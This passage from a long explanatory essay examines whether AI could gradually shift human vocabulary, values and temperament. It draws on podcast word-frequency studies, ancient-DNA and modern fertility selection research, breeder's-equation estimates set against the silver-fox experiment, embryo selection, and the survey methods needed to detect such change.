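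*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that unscripted speech has moved moderately towards words that AI favours, but the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that AI may be amplifying changes that had already begun. Yakura and colleagues tested this possibility by looking for similar turning points before ChatGPT's release, and found none.

Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer in the podcasts. The podcast data are therefore evidence of a shift in average word use, but they do not show that speech has lost variety. They are also only indirect evidence about values, because someone can say "meticulous" more often without caring more about precision.

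### What could push back

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell, ending 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the broad sample. By then people had begun to mock the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common.

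In the two-pull model, deliberate avoidance increases b, and a change in what models favour moves T. Competition between companies could also give different people different values of T. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, while Elon Musk's company xAI has promoted its chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". If people choose a chatbot that shares their politics, they may move further apart while the average stays the same.

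Competition between models protects variety only if the models differ, and rival models may still resemble one another more than their users do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research finding that training models to behave as developers want narrows the range of concepts they express, and that no model matches the diversity of a human population.

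Personalisation could help preserve differences between people. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, assistants pull each user towards that user's own past rather than pulling everyone towards the same point. But if the assistants also learn from one another's output, they can become alike faster than they adapt to their users. Qiu and colleagues warn that a personalised chatbot could still trap its user in a loop, replacing one large echo chamber with millions of small ones. That would preserve variety across the population while making each person harder to persuade.

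Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for considering only feedback that strengthens a trend. People also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Political systems also differ, so a change that spreads quickly in the United States might meet stricter rules in the European Union. Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse.

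This is a strong objection to any forecast that extends a pull of 2% a year for a century, but it is weaker for changes people don't notice. The textile workers knew machines were taking their work, but only 15 of the 496 people in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary. "Delve" may have provoked a reaction because it was easy to spot and joke about. A slow shift in how much people value independence would be much harder to notice, and people might not organise against it until it was already large.

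People who resist AI's influence could also end up further from it than they started, as the fall in the use of "delve" suggests. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it. If people chose their values partly to distinguish themselves from the other side, AI would make the population more divided, even if every chatbot nudged its users towards the same values.

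## Genetic selection: how fast temperament could change

The loyalists and radicals in Jedlička's imagined conflict could change their minds within a few years, but their genes would stay the same. The next generation would differ genetically only if temperament affected who had children. Breeders have shown that this kind of selection can change temperament quickly in foxes. Researchers can now use ancient DNA to estimate how fast it has done so in people.

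### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 people from recent times. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether when people lived helped predict how common the variant was. They accounted for how closely everyone in the sample was related, because migration could otherwise look like selection.

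The team found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant steadily more or less common, compared with at most 21 in any earlier study. Many of these variants affect immunity. One that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from near zero to a frequency of about 20% in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected people against an infection. Even so, steady selection explains only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency, and the rest came from migration, chance and short-lived selection.

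Behavioural traits depend on thousands of variants, most of them too weak to detect one at a time. The team therefore calculated polygenic scores from 563 sets of genetic results and tested whether the average scores had moved. For 44 of them, all three of the team's statistical tests found a shift. These are some of the largest and most discussed:

| What the score predicts today | Change in the average score per 10,000 years |
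|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 SD |
| Household income | +1.12 SD |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 SD |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 SD |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 SD |
| Smoking | −0.68 SD |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 SD |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 SD |

None of the twelve traits the paper discusses in detail is a direct measure of temperament, such as fearfulness, aggression or sociability.

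### The warnings about behaviour

Akbari and colleagues caution that a shift in a behavioural score is not evidence of selection on the trait the score is named after. The scores come from people in modern industrial societies, and a variant that goes with longer schooling today may have had a different effect in a Bronze Age farmer. Household income, years of schooling and intelligence test results could not have been measured in societies without writing, and such societies account for most of the period.

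The variants behind these three scores also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of traits linked to type 2 diabetes. Selection might have acted on how people stored fat and raised the schooling score as a side effect. The cognitive and non-cognitive parts of the schooling score both rose, by amounts that did not differ significantly. A score for brain volume showed no change.

The timing is another reason for caution. Most of the rise in the three scores happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the trend then moved towards zero. Selection has lowered the schooling score in Iceland over the past century.

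The schooling result seems fairly solid, since it reappeared when the team weighted the variants by their effects in East Asians, whose ancestry is unrelated to the ancient migrations within Europe. It also reappeared, more weakly, with effects estimated by comparing members of the same family. So selection probably favoured these variants, but nobody knows why.

### Why a score and a trait have different units

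A 0.74 SD shift in a genetic score corresponds to a much smaller shift in the trait, because the SD here measures the spread of scores among people, and the scores predict personality poorly. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* combined data from up to 682,688 people and tested the resulting scores on 4,532 others. The scores explained only 1 to 3% of the variation in each Big Five trait. For neuroticism the figure was 2%, a correlation of about 0.14 between score and trait.

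Suppose, hypothetically, that the average genetic score for neuroticism had fallen by 0.74 SD since the first farmers. If nothing else affecting neuroticism had changed, average neuroticism itself would have fallen by 0.74 × 0.14, or about 0.1 SD.

But such an inaccurate score is a blurred measure of all the genes involved. If selection had acted on neuroticism itself and moved all the relevant variants together, the score would register only part of the movement. The change in the trait would then be

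change in score × h²/r

where r is the correlation between score and trait. With a heritability of 0.4, that is 0.74 × 0.4/0.14, or about 2.1 SD. The same movement in the score could therefore mean a trivial change in the trait or a very large one. Both figures also leave out the environment, which may have altered ancient people's temperament far more than their genes did.

### Selection in modern Britain

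Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, looked for selection among people who are mostly still alive. They used data from UK Biobank, a British health study, to calculate 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people. They divided each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year and measured how this ratio varied with each score.

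The slope of that relationship gives the change in the average score over one generation. If people whose score is 1 SD higher have 2% more children, the average among the children will be about 0.02 SD higher. Multiplying by heritability is unnecessary because the score is based only on genes.

After the researchers corrected for the kinds of people who volunteer for health studies, 23 of the 33 scores had a significant slope. The correction increased the slopes by an average of 48%, so uncorrected estimates would have understated the selection. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings or better health tended to have fewer children. Those whose scores predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression or taking up smoking early tended to have more.

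Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui describe the effects as small. Several average scores rose or fell by about 0.05 SD over 30 years of births, though emigration and differences in who volunteered may have caused part of the change.

Selection also varied between groups. The slopes were typically 249% larger among people with the least education than among those with the most, and 595% larger in the lowest income group than in the highest. They were also larger among people who had had more than three sexual partners and among those not living with a partner. For many scores, selection ran in opposite directions among women who became mothers early and women who became mothers late.

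### Income, time and children

The explanation that Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui favour comes from economics. A higher wage makes children more affordable, which is the income effect. It also makes the time spent raising them more expensive in lost earnings, which is the substitution effect. In their basic model, a wage increase changes the appeal of another child by

−b·u′(Y) − b·Y·u″(Y)

Here b is the time a child takes, Y is income and u is the satisfaction that income brings, so u′ is the value of a little more money and u″ is how quickly that value falls as people get richer. The first term, the substitution effect, is always negative, and the second, the income effect, is positive.

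For a fuller version of the model, they choose a common form of u in which the value of extra money falls as Y^−σ. Putting this into the expression turns it into

−b(1 − σ)Y^−σ

If σ is below 1, the result is negative, so people who can earn more have fewer children. It gets closer to zero as income rises, which fits the weaker selection among richer people. It is more negative when children take up more of a parent's time, which fits the stronger selection among people without a partner.

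The scores that most strongly predicted low earnings also tended to be associated with having more children, as the theory implies. Education accounted for about a quarter of the typical link between a score and family size.

The researchers also considered whether selection was really acting on risk-taking. Self-described risk-takers did differ from other people in how many children they had, but adjusting for risk-taking left the slopes almost unchanged. This is some evidence that selection was not acting mainly on risk-taking, although a single yes-or-no question measures it only crudely.

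Temperament could still change as a side effect of selection on other traits. In *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, Fieder and Huber (2026) studied a genetic score for delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, in 5,693 people from Wisconsin. People with variants linked to impatience also tended to have variants linked to less education and an earlier first child. If selection favours early parenthood, it may also make people slightly more impatient.

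### Personality and number of children

Because scores predict personality so poorly, studies that measure personality itself are useful. Sweden has unusually good records because nearly every young man once had to take military tests that included an interview with a psychologist. In *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes*, Peters (2025) followed 651,790 men born between 1963 and 1979 until they were aged 39 to 55. Psychologists had rated about 80% of them from 1 to 5 for emotional stability and for "social maturity", which covers extraversion, responsibility and independence.

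Men with the lowest rating for social maturity had 1.37 children on average, and men with the highest had 2.03. Emotional stability showed a similar pattern. Nearly all of the gap for social maturity came from men who had no children. They made up 37% of the lowest group and 10% of the highest. Among fathers, the averages work out to about 2.2 and 2.3. Temperament seems to have affected whether these men became fathers much more than how many children fathers had.

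The pattern also held between brothers, so differences between families can't explain it. Income and education explained a good part of it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of selection. If the difference is spread evenly across the ratings, and one SD is a little less than one rating point, men who were 1 SD more socially mature had about 8% more children. That gives an S of 0.08 SD for men. The study did not cover women. If they showed no such pattern, S for both sexes together would be 0.04 SD. With a heritability of 0.4, R would be 0.016 SD per generation, or one SD in about 1,800 years.

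Even this estimate may be too high, because the breeder's equation assumes the link between temperament and family size is genetic. A childhood illness might leave one brother both anxious and single. That would lower his rating and his number of children without changing the next generation's genes.

The Swedish and British results also seem to disagree. In Sweden, emotionally stable men had more children, while in Britain, people with genetic variants that raise the risk of depression tended to have more children. Both results could be right, because the studies differ in country, sex and whether they measured traits or genetic variants. But together they don't show temperament now evolving in one direction.

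*Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache, a Natural-Fertility Population* (Bailey, Walker and colleagues, 2013) examined the Ache of Paraguay, who had large families, used little contraception and lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. A standard questionnaire worked badly there, and for three of the Big Five traits, people's descriptions of themselves did not match an outsider's at all. The team therefore relied partly on ratings by Kim Hill, an anthropologist and co-author who had worked with Ache communities for over 30 years.

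Men whom Hill rated 1 SD more extraverted had about 0.57 more children than other men their age. The result was borderline (p = 0.07), and Hill may unconsciously have rated fathers of large families as more outgoing, but a study in Senegal had found the same link. Men's agreeableness and neuroticism had no detectable link to their number of children, though with about 70 men the study could easily have missed a modest one. The heritability estimates ranged from 0.09 for openness to 0.79 for extraversion, but their margins of error were too wide to show much about whether personality is more or less heritable among the Ache than elsewhere.

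*Big Five Personality Traits and Trajectories of Fertility Expectations* (Özoruç, Vermunt and colleagues, 2025) used surveys that asked 5,231 childless adults in the Netherlands, over as many as 15 years, whether they expected to have children. Those who consistently said yes were more agreeable and extraverted than some of the other groups. Only 15% became parents during the study, so most of the evidence concerns expectations rather than births. Earlier research, as summarized in the paper, usually links extraversion and agreeableness with having more children and openness with having fewer, but findings on neuroticism and conscientiousness conflict.

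Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to low aggression. If that link is partly genetic, selection may already be making some populations slightly gentler, independently of AI.

### How much faster the foxes changed

The foxes' selection intensity of about 1.7 SD and heritability of about 0.35 imply a response of about 0.6 SD per generation. Dugatkin describes the selection as breeding from the tamest 10%, which gives nearly the same intensity.

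The foxes' actual progress seems to have been slower. Trut reports that "elite" foxes rose from 2% of the population in the sixth generation to 35% in the twentieth. If tameness follows a bell curve and the standard for an elite fox stayed the same, the average rose by about 1.7 SD in those 14 generations, or 0.12 SD per generation. The real change may have been larger if the breeders raised their standards over time.

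Still, this was fast enough that the behaviour of the tame and aggressive foxes soon stopped overlapping, and the institute had to score them on two different scales (Kukekova, Temnykh and colleagues, 2011, *Genetics of behavior in the silver fox*). Fruit flies changed at a similar rate. In *Quantitative Genomics of Aggressive Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, lines bred for high and low aggression were 3.3 SD apart after 25 to 28 generations, or about 0.06 SD per generation in each direction.

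For ancient humans, 10,000 years is about 345 generations of 29 years each. A score that moved by 0.74 SD in that time moved by an average of about 0.002 SD per generation.

Suppose that AI curation made docility an advantage, so that people who were 1 SD more docile had 10% more children (say, 2.2 instead of 2). The strength of selection and the heritability (0.4) are the same as in the earlier fearfulness example, so average docility would rise by 0.04 SD per generation. AI curation would have to keep favouring docility for 25 generations, until about 2750, to raise the average by 1 SD.

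| Population | Change per generation | Time to move one SD |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes, calculated from the breeding | 0.6 SD | about 2 years |
| Foxes, estimated from the share of elite foxes | 0.12 SD | about 8 years |
| People, if docility brought 10% more children | 0.04 SD | about 725 years |
| Swedish men's social maturity, rough estimate | 0.016 SD | about 1,800 years |
| Ancient West Eurasians, schizophrenia score | 0.002 SD of the score | about 13,500 years |

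By these estimates, the foxes changed about 55 to 280 times as fast per generation as the ancient humans. Because the foxes breed every year, the ratio per year is 29 times larger. The comparison is loose because the ancient figure measures change in a score rather than in the trait itself. But even if the trait had moved nearly three times as far as the score, as in the neuroticism example, the foxes would have changed at least 20 times as fast per generation.

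Human traits that are closely tied to reproduction can evolve faster. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a historical population in Canada in which natural selection lowered women's age at first birth by about three years over 140 years. But having children early directly increases the number of children a woman can have, while docility could affect family size only indirectly.

### Dating systems

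The Swedish results suggest that AI would influence selection most by affecting whether people have any children, for example through dating systems. These systems could increase the advantage that sociable men already have if they favoured confident people, or reduce it if they helped shy people find partners.

A dating system could also match people by similarity. Among the Ache, the correlation between partners was 0.41 for conscientiousness and 0.43 for openness, compared with 0.04 to 0.16 for personality traits in a large Western sample. If an app paired people who were similarly timid or bold, more of their children would be very timid or very bold. The pairing alone would not change the children's average temperament, but later selection would have more variation to act on.

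So far, this argument rests mostly on how selection works. The Swedish men were at least 39 when the records ended in 2018, and most would have met their children's mothers before AI had much influence on dating. Evidence that an app changes who goes on dates would not be enough either, because selection depends on how many children people have, which researchers can't count until years later.

### Companions that replace partners

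An AI companion could reduce births by replacing a partner, or increase them by giving a lonely person practice and confidence. None of the trials of daily chatbot use lasted long enough to show an effect on births.

Even a substantial effect on births would change temperament slowly. Suppose AI companions led 5% of each generation to remain childless, and these people were on average 0.5 SD less sociable than everyone else. S would be 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025 SD, and R would be 0.01 SD per generation. At that rate, average sociability would rise by 1 SD in about 2,900 years. This rise in childlessness would be a major social change within a few decades, but its genetic effect on temperament would still be hard to detect.

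If AI companions mainly kept shy people from having children, the next generation would be slightly more outgoing by nature, even if it spent much of its time talking to machines.

### Changes in work

The economic model suggests how AI could affect family size through pay and working hours. If AI took over half the work of raising a child, b would halve, and so would the effect of wages on the appeal of another child at any given income. Selection against variants that predict high earnings should then weaken. If AI replaced so many jobs that most people lived on payments unconnected to work, they would lose no wages by looking after children. Only the income effect would remain, and richer people would tend to have more children.

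A fall in educated workers' pay would have a less predictable effect on how many children they have. They would lose less income by having children, but they would also have less money to spend on them.

Selection might act differently on men and women. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, found that women with only primary education had the most children in every generation born between 1925 and 1977. But among men born since the 1950s, the least educated had the fewest. The data may exaggerate the gap among men, because Estonian records omit some fathers, probably more often those with little education. Still, if AI changed which temperaments did well at school and work, selection could favour a trait in men and disfavour it in women, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

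The evidence for the economic model is mostly correlational and comes from people born before 1970. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for as AI changes work, but not to predict how many children people will have in an economy unlike any the model has been tested on.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and some companies offer to calculate a polygenic score for each one. Choosing an embryo by its score is much closer to what the fox breeders did, because someone chooses which genes go into the next generation. AI could make this selection more powerful by improving the scores or advising parents which embryo to pick.

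The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the best score, compared with picking one at random, is roughly

k · r · √½

As before, r is the correlation between score and trait. The best embryo is typically k standard deviations above the average of the embryos, where k is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The factor √½ accounts for siblings' genes varying less than those of unrelated people.

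With today's score for neuroticism and ten usable embryos, which is more than many patients have, the gain is 1.54 × 0.14 × 0.71, or about 0.15 SD. No parent could notice so small a difference in one child. But if all parents selected embryos this way and in the same direction, the population average would move by 0.15 SD in a generation, nearly four times as fast as in the docility example. If only 3% of children were born from such selection, the average would move by less than 0.005 SD.

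Better scores would make the gain much larger. If a score captured all the heritable variation in a trait with a heritability of 0.4, r would be 0.63 and the gain would be about 0.7 SD. That is slightly more than the response calculated for the foxes, but a human generation takes 29 years.

Actual gains today would probably be smaller. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui note that polygenic scores can look more powerful than they are, partly because parents' genes also shape the home a child grows up in. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of a score's accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. The overlap between the variants for schooling and diabetes suggests that selecting on one score would also shift others.

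Parents would also have to want the same thing. If half chose bold children and half chose calm ones, average temperament would not change. But if millions of couples asked the same few AI systems which embryo to choose, and those systems tended to recommend the calmer one, their choices could consistently favor calmness without any government or company deciding to breed calmer people. This would be the closest human equivalent to the fox experiment, and it would require IVF to become far more common than it is.

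### Why the direction may not last

Culture can change which temperaments are advantageous much faster than selection can change temperament itself. When the Ache began to settle near other Paraguayans in the 1970s, young men who quickly learned Spanish and outside customs gained status, and some gained the wives of older men who adapted more slowly. A trait that had made a man a good husband in the forest might have given him little advantage ten years later.

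Governments can have similar effects. In Soviet Estonia, the state controlled most housing, and young couples were much more likely to get a flat if they were married with a child. Meitern and Hõrak list this as one reason births rose there in the late 1960s while they fell in most of Europe. Such a rule gives people of every temperament a reason to have children early, and may weaken any reproductive advantage one temperament had before.

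Culture can also strengthen selection. Özoruç and colleagues suggest that personality matters more for parenthood now that contraception and weaker social pressure let people choose whether to have children. Shyness, for example, makes little difference to who becomes a parent if nearly everyone marries and has children, but it may make a large difference when people are free not to.

Ancient DNA also shows that some variants spread and later declined. One variant, which makes people with two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%. Akbari and colleagues suggest this happened because different diseases were common at different times.

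Selection today may be just as temporary. Several British scores moved by about 0.05 SD in 30 years. At that rate, a score would shift by about 17 SD in 10,000 years, but the largest shift among the twelve traits in the ancient DNA study was 1.8 SD.

A forecast depends heavily on whether selection keeps favouring the same direction. In the docility example, 25 generations of steady selection at 0.04 SD per generation add up to one SD. If the favoured direction were instead random in each generation, with equal odds either way, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical net change would be only 0.04 × √25, or 0.2 SD, and no one could predict whether it would be towards more docility or less.

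## How such change would be detected

Only a large survey could detect a shift as small as the 0.04 standard deviations per generation in the docility example. But a survey average can move without anyone's character changing, and AI is only one of many things that could move it.

### People, generations and respondents

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds or, as Firebaugh points out in *Where does social change come from?*, because younger people replace older ones. Discussions of public opinion often assume the first explanation. Survey results can also shift because a different mix of people answered.

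Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey asks adults how much they value independence, from 0 to 10:

| Year of birth | Share of adults, 2026 | Average, 2026 | Share of adults, 2036 | Average, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 30% | 6.0 | 15% | 5.8 |
| 1960 to 2008 | 70% | 5.0 | 70% | 4.8 |
| After 2008 | too young | – | 15% | 4.0 |

The average for all adults falls from 5.30 to 4.83. Both of the older groups dropped by 0.2, so without any deaths or new adults the average would have been 5.10. People changing therefore accounts for 0.20 of the drop, and the replacement of one generation by another for 0.27. (Calculating replacement first makes these 0.17 and 0.30.) Now suppose the 2036 survey reaches too many young adults, so that they make up 25% of the answers, and too few people from the middle group. The measured average will be 4.75, and the extra drop of 0.08 comes only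 from who answered.

Real surveys cover dozens of birth years, so Firebaugh's method fits a line to all the answers:

score = a + b₁ × (survey year) + b₂ × (birth year)

Multiplying b₁ by the number of years elapsed estimates how much people changed. Multiplying b₂ by the rise in respondents' average birth year estimates the effect of replacement. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied this method to 39,772 Americans' answers from 1973 to 2018. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that acceptance of same-sex relationships grew mostly because people of all generations changed their minds. If AI affected only people who grew up with it, the population's average would move slowly over decades, even if the effect on each of them was large.

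Weighting can correct for a survey having too many young people, but not for a change in the kind of young people who answer it. Gummer (2019) offers some reassurance about age in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change*, finding that generational bias in who answered the main American and German social surveys stayed fairly low and stable from 1980 to 2012. That may not hold for online surveys in the 2020s, or for chat logs such as those Qiu and colleagues studied, where the users may differ from month to month.

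Researchers also need to know whether a change lasts, which takes at least three measurements of the same people. If someone's values change permanently between the first and second surveys, the third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If people only fluctuate around a settled view, the third answer should resemble the first two equally. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested which pattern better fit 536 sets of answers from Americans surveyed three times, about two years apart. The settled pattern fit better in 71% of the sets and lasting change in 16%, with the rest unclear. Gun ownership was among the few clear cases of lasting change, as expected, since people who acquire a gun still own it at later surveys unless they get rid of it.

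The method can detect whether some people changed permanently, but not how many did. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) found lasting change somewhat more often among younger people. A study that measures AI users only before and after can't distinguish lasting change from temporary change.

### Age, period and cohort

AI could change people of every age at once, which demographers call a period effect. It could also change mainly those who grew up with it, which is a cohort effect. Ordinary ageing changes people too, and a survey can't fully separate the three because

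age = survey year − birth year

Suppose anxiety at any given age rises by 0.02 SD each year. The times may be making everyone 0.02 SD more anxious each year, with no effect of age or birth year. Or the times may have no effect, while each year of ageing adds 0.02 SD and so does being born a year later. Both explanations predict the same score for every person in every survey, so a larger survey would not help to tell them apart. In general, adding any number k to the yearly effects of age and birth year, and subtracting k from the yearly effect of the survey date, fits the data equally well.

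Following the same people over time doesn't solve the problem either. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such studies don't separate the effects of ageing from those of the period people are living through.

Two very large studies disagree about how anxiety-related traits have changed across generations. McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Social Dispositions, Stable Prosocial Traits*, analysed online personality tests that 773,714 people took between 1993 and 2023. Each generation was more anxious and self-conscious than the last, and less keen on company and excitement, while self-discipline hardly differed. People born after 1994 were as cautious at 25 as the generation born from 1965 to 1979 had been at 35. But Roemer, Bonner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond age and generations*, analysed data on more than two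 million people from 2003 to 2022 and found that neuroticism, the broad trait that includes anxiety, fell from one generation to the next.

The studies differed in their samples, questions and assumptions. McCarthy and colleagues used a model that treats periods and generations as random variations around the effect of age, which they say only partly addresses the problem. They also compared people of the same age from different generations, but those people took the test in different years, so the comparison mixes generation with period. Roemer and colleagues assumed only that certain traits move in a known direction with age. This assumption, which readers can inspect, gives a range of possible answers. Fosse, who developed a method of this kind and tried it on prostate cancer and homicide rates, found that such ranges can be nearly as informative as a single estimate.

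The ambiguity affects only steady trends. If anxiety rose at a constant rate for twenty years and then, in 2023, began rising twice as fast at every age, researchers could detect the acceleration in survey data. Finding its cause would still be difficult, because other things besides chatbots were new that year.

Another option is to measure the process through which a period or generation is thought to affect people. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, by Winship and Harding, shows that this can sometimes separate the effects of age, period and generation. For AI, researchers would record which AI systems people used and for how long, instead of treating the year 2026 as a stand-in for chatbot use.

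### Whether the question still means the same thing

Even the same people answering the same question may no longer be answering it in the same sense. Psychologists say a questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whichever group or year they belong to. A simple model of one answer is

answer = τ + λ × trait + error

where τ is the answer expected from someone whose trait score is zero and λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. To compare averages across years, researchers need both numbers to stay the same. Suppose extraverts used to agree that they often go to parties, but young people now meet their friends in online games. The party question's τ would fall, and extraversion would seem to fall with it.

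Researchers can detect a change in how a question works by comparing it with other questions about the same trait. If answers about parties drop while answers about being talkative don't, the party question probably no longer measures extraversion in the same way. But if something other than the trait shifts the answers to every question by a matching amount, the result looks exactly like a change in the trait. AI might cause such a shift. People judge themselves partly by comparison, and someone who spends hours with a chatbot that never loses its temper may start to rate themselves as impatient without becoming any less patient. Ratings by friends would help only if the friends' standards hadn't changed too.

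A newer problem is that survey answers may not come from a person. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of the participants they surveyed on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The same year, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated answers.

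If a fraction q of a survey's answers comes from AI, and those answers differ from people's by D on average, the survey's average moves by qD. If 10% of answers come from chatbots that rate themselves 1 SD more conscientious than people do, average conscientiousness would appear to rise by 0.1 SD, which could hide a real fall. Recruiting people by postal address makes fake respondents rarer, but a real respondent can still paste in a chatbot's answers, so some interviews need to be in person.

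### The fall in conscientiousness

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that conscientiousness among young Americans was in "freefall" and that smartphones and streaming services were likely causes. The data came from the Understanding America Study, an online panel run by the University of Southern California. Its members rate nine statements about themselves, such as being a reliable worker, from 1 to 5, for a total between 9 and 45. Among people aged 16 to 39, the average total fell from 35.51 in 2015–2017 to 33.26 in the round that began in 2023.

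The psychologist Chris Ferguson, in *No, Conscientiousness Hasn't Collapsed Among Young People in Recent Years*, called the decline a "very small effect". Brown (2025), in *Is Conscientiousness Cratering?*, objected that the newspaper's chart was confusing and misleading. The chart shows the percentile at which young people's average score would have ranked among all adults in 2014, which drops from about 45 to just under 30. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall from the 45th percentile to the 30th is a fall of 0.40 SD. The raw drop of 2.25 points, divided by a standard deviation of about 5.6, is also 0.40 SD, so the chart and the raw scores show the same change.

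Spread over eight years, that change is 0.05 SD a year, two and a half times the typical movement of an average personality trait in the surveys that Wright and colleagues analysed. Quantic Foundry, a company that studies video-game players, compares it to everyone losing six IQ points.

Part of the fall came from individuals changing. *Differential personality change earlier and later in the coronavirus pandemic* (Sutin, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,109 members of the same panel. Conscientiousness did not change significantly in 2020, but in 2021 and early 2022 it was about 0.1 SD below its pre-pandemic level, and about 0.2 SD below it among people under 30. These estimates account for a slow decline over the whole study. The newspaper's figures also reflect turnover in the 16-to-39 group, as people leave it when they turn 40 and teenagers join.

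The last answers in the study by Sutin and colleagues date from February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT could not have caused the early part of the decline. AI-ranked feeds were already common and could have contributed, but so could lockdowns, closed schools and political conflict.

There are other explanations that involve no change in character:

- Young people have heard for years that phones make them distracted, so they may judge themselves more harshly, as Brown suggests.
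- The questions may have changed meaning. The psychologist Brent Donnellan told Ferguson that this needs testing, because working and studying from home altered what some of them refer to.
- People may have become more candid. In the panel's underlying trend, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness all fell while neuroticism rose, so every trait moved in the less flattering direction.
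- The panel has been growing, and newer members may differ from older ones.

Ferguson's objection that the panel represents only frequent internet users is weaker, because the university recruits members by postal address. Sutin and colleagues confirm that it also supplies a device and internet access to people who need them.

Most other data do not show the fall. Roemer and colleagues found that conscientiousness rose from 2003 to 2022, and McCarthy and colleagues found that self-discipline was stable across generations. Hogan Assessments' *Personality Change in the Misinformation Age* reports almost no change in scores on the company's own scale among more than 770,000 people tested between 2015 and 2022. But Hogan sells tests to employers, and people who take a test for work have a reason to seem conscientious. The company also altered its test in 2018 and attributed the differences between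 years to the alteration, so a real change in the same years could have gone unnoticed. In contrast, Quantic Foundry found that interest in strategy and planning fell by 0.44 SD among 1.85 million gamers over about the same decade.

The panel's answers changed by a meaningful amount, but it is uncertain whether young Americans are less conscientious than they were. The only evidence so far that phones or AI are responsible is the timing. Ferguson found that reported social media use in the panel had been flat since 2019, but the question was crude, and AI could choose more of what people saw even if total use stayed flat.

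### Rollouts, logs and behaviour

To find out whether AI caused a shift, researchers need to compare similar people whose exposure to AI differs for reasons unrelated to their character. Companies and governments create such differences when they introduce a system in some places before others. If anxiety rises by 0.12 SD where an AI tutor has been introduced and by 0.08 SD where it has not yet arrived, the estimated effect is 0.04 SD. This assumes that anxiety would otherwise have risen at the same rate in both groups of places.

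In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges, which began in 2004. Students' reported mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook reached their college. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook rules out most other explanations, because a national event would have affected both groups. It also captures the effect of living among other users, which an experiment on scattered individuals would miss.

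The British government's planned AI tutors offer a better opportunity, because a lottery could decide which schools get them first. Researchers would have to act early, since the comparison ends once every school has the tutor. They would also need to randomise whole schools, because if only half of a class had the tutor, the other half might pick up the same habits from their friends, and the difference between the two halves would understate the effect.

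Panels with logged use can follow people for much longer than a rollout lasts. People remember their screen time badly, so logs from consenting users' devices are better than questionnaires. To measure AI curation, the logs should separate what an AI system chose for people from what they searched for. Logs alone can't identify a cause, because anxious people may seek out chatbots. They are most useful when combined with a lottery, to record who used the tutor and how much.

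Tests like those the fox researchers used also exist for people. A researcher can measure stress hormones before and after a frustrating task, let participants retaliate against an unfair partner in a game played for money, or count how many return a form on time. Each test measures a person's temperament only crudely, but if behaviour, friends' ratings and self-descriptions all showed the same shift, it would be hard to attribute it to a change in how people fill in questionnaires.

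### What deactivation trials achieved and missed

In the largest experiments on withdrawing a technology of this kind, researchers paid people to leave social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which the group spent with friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, they knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Several weeks after the payments ended, they still used Facebook less than the comparison group.

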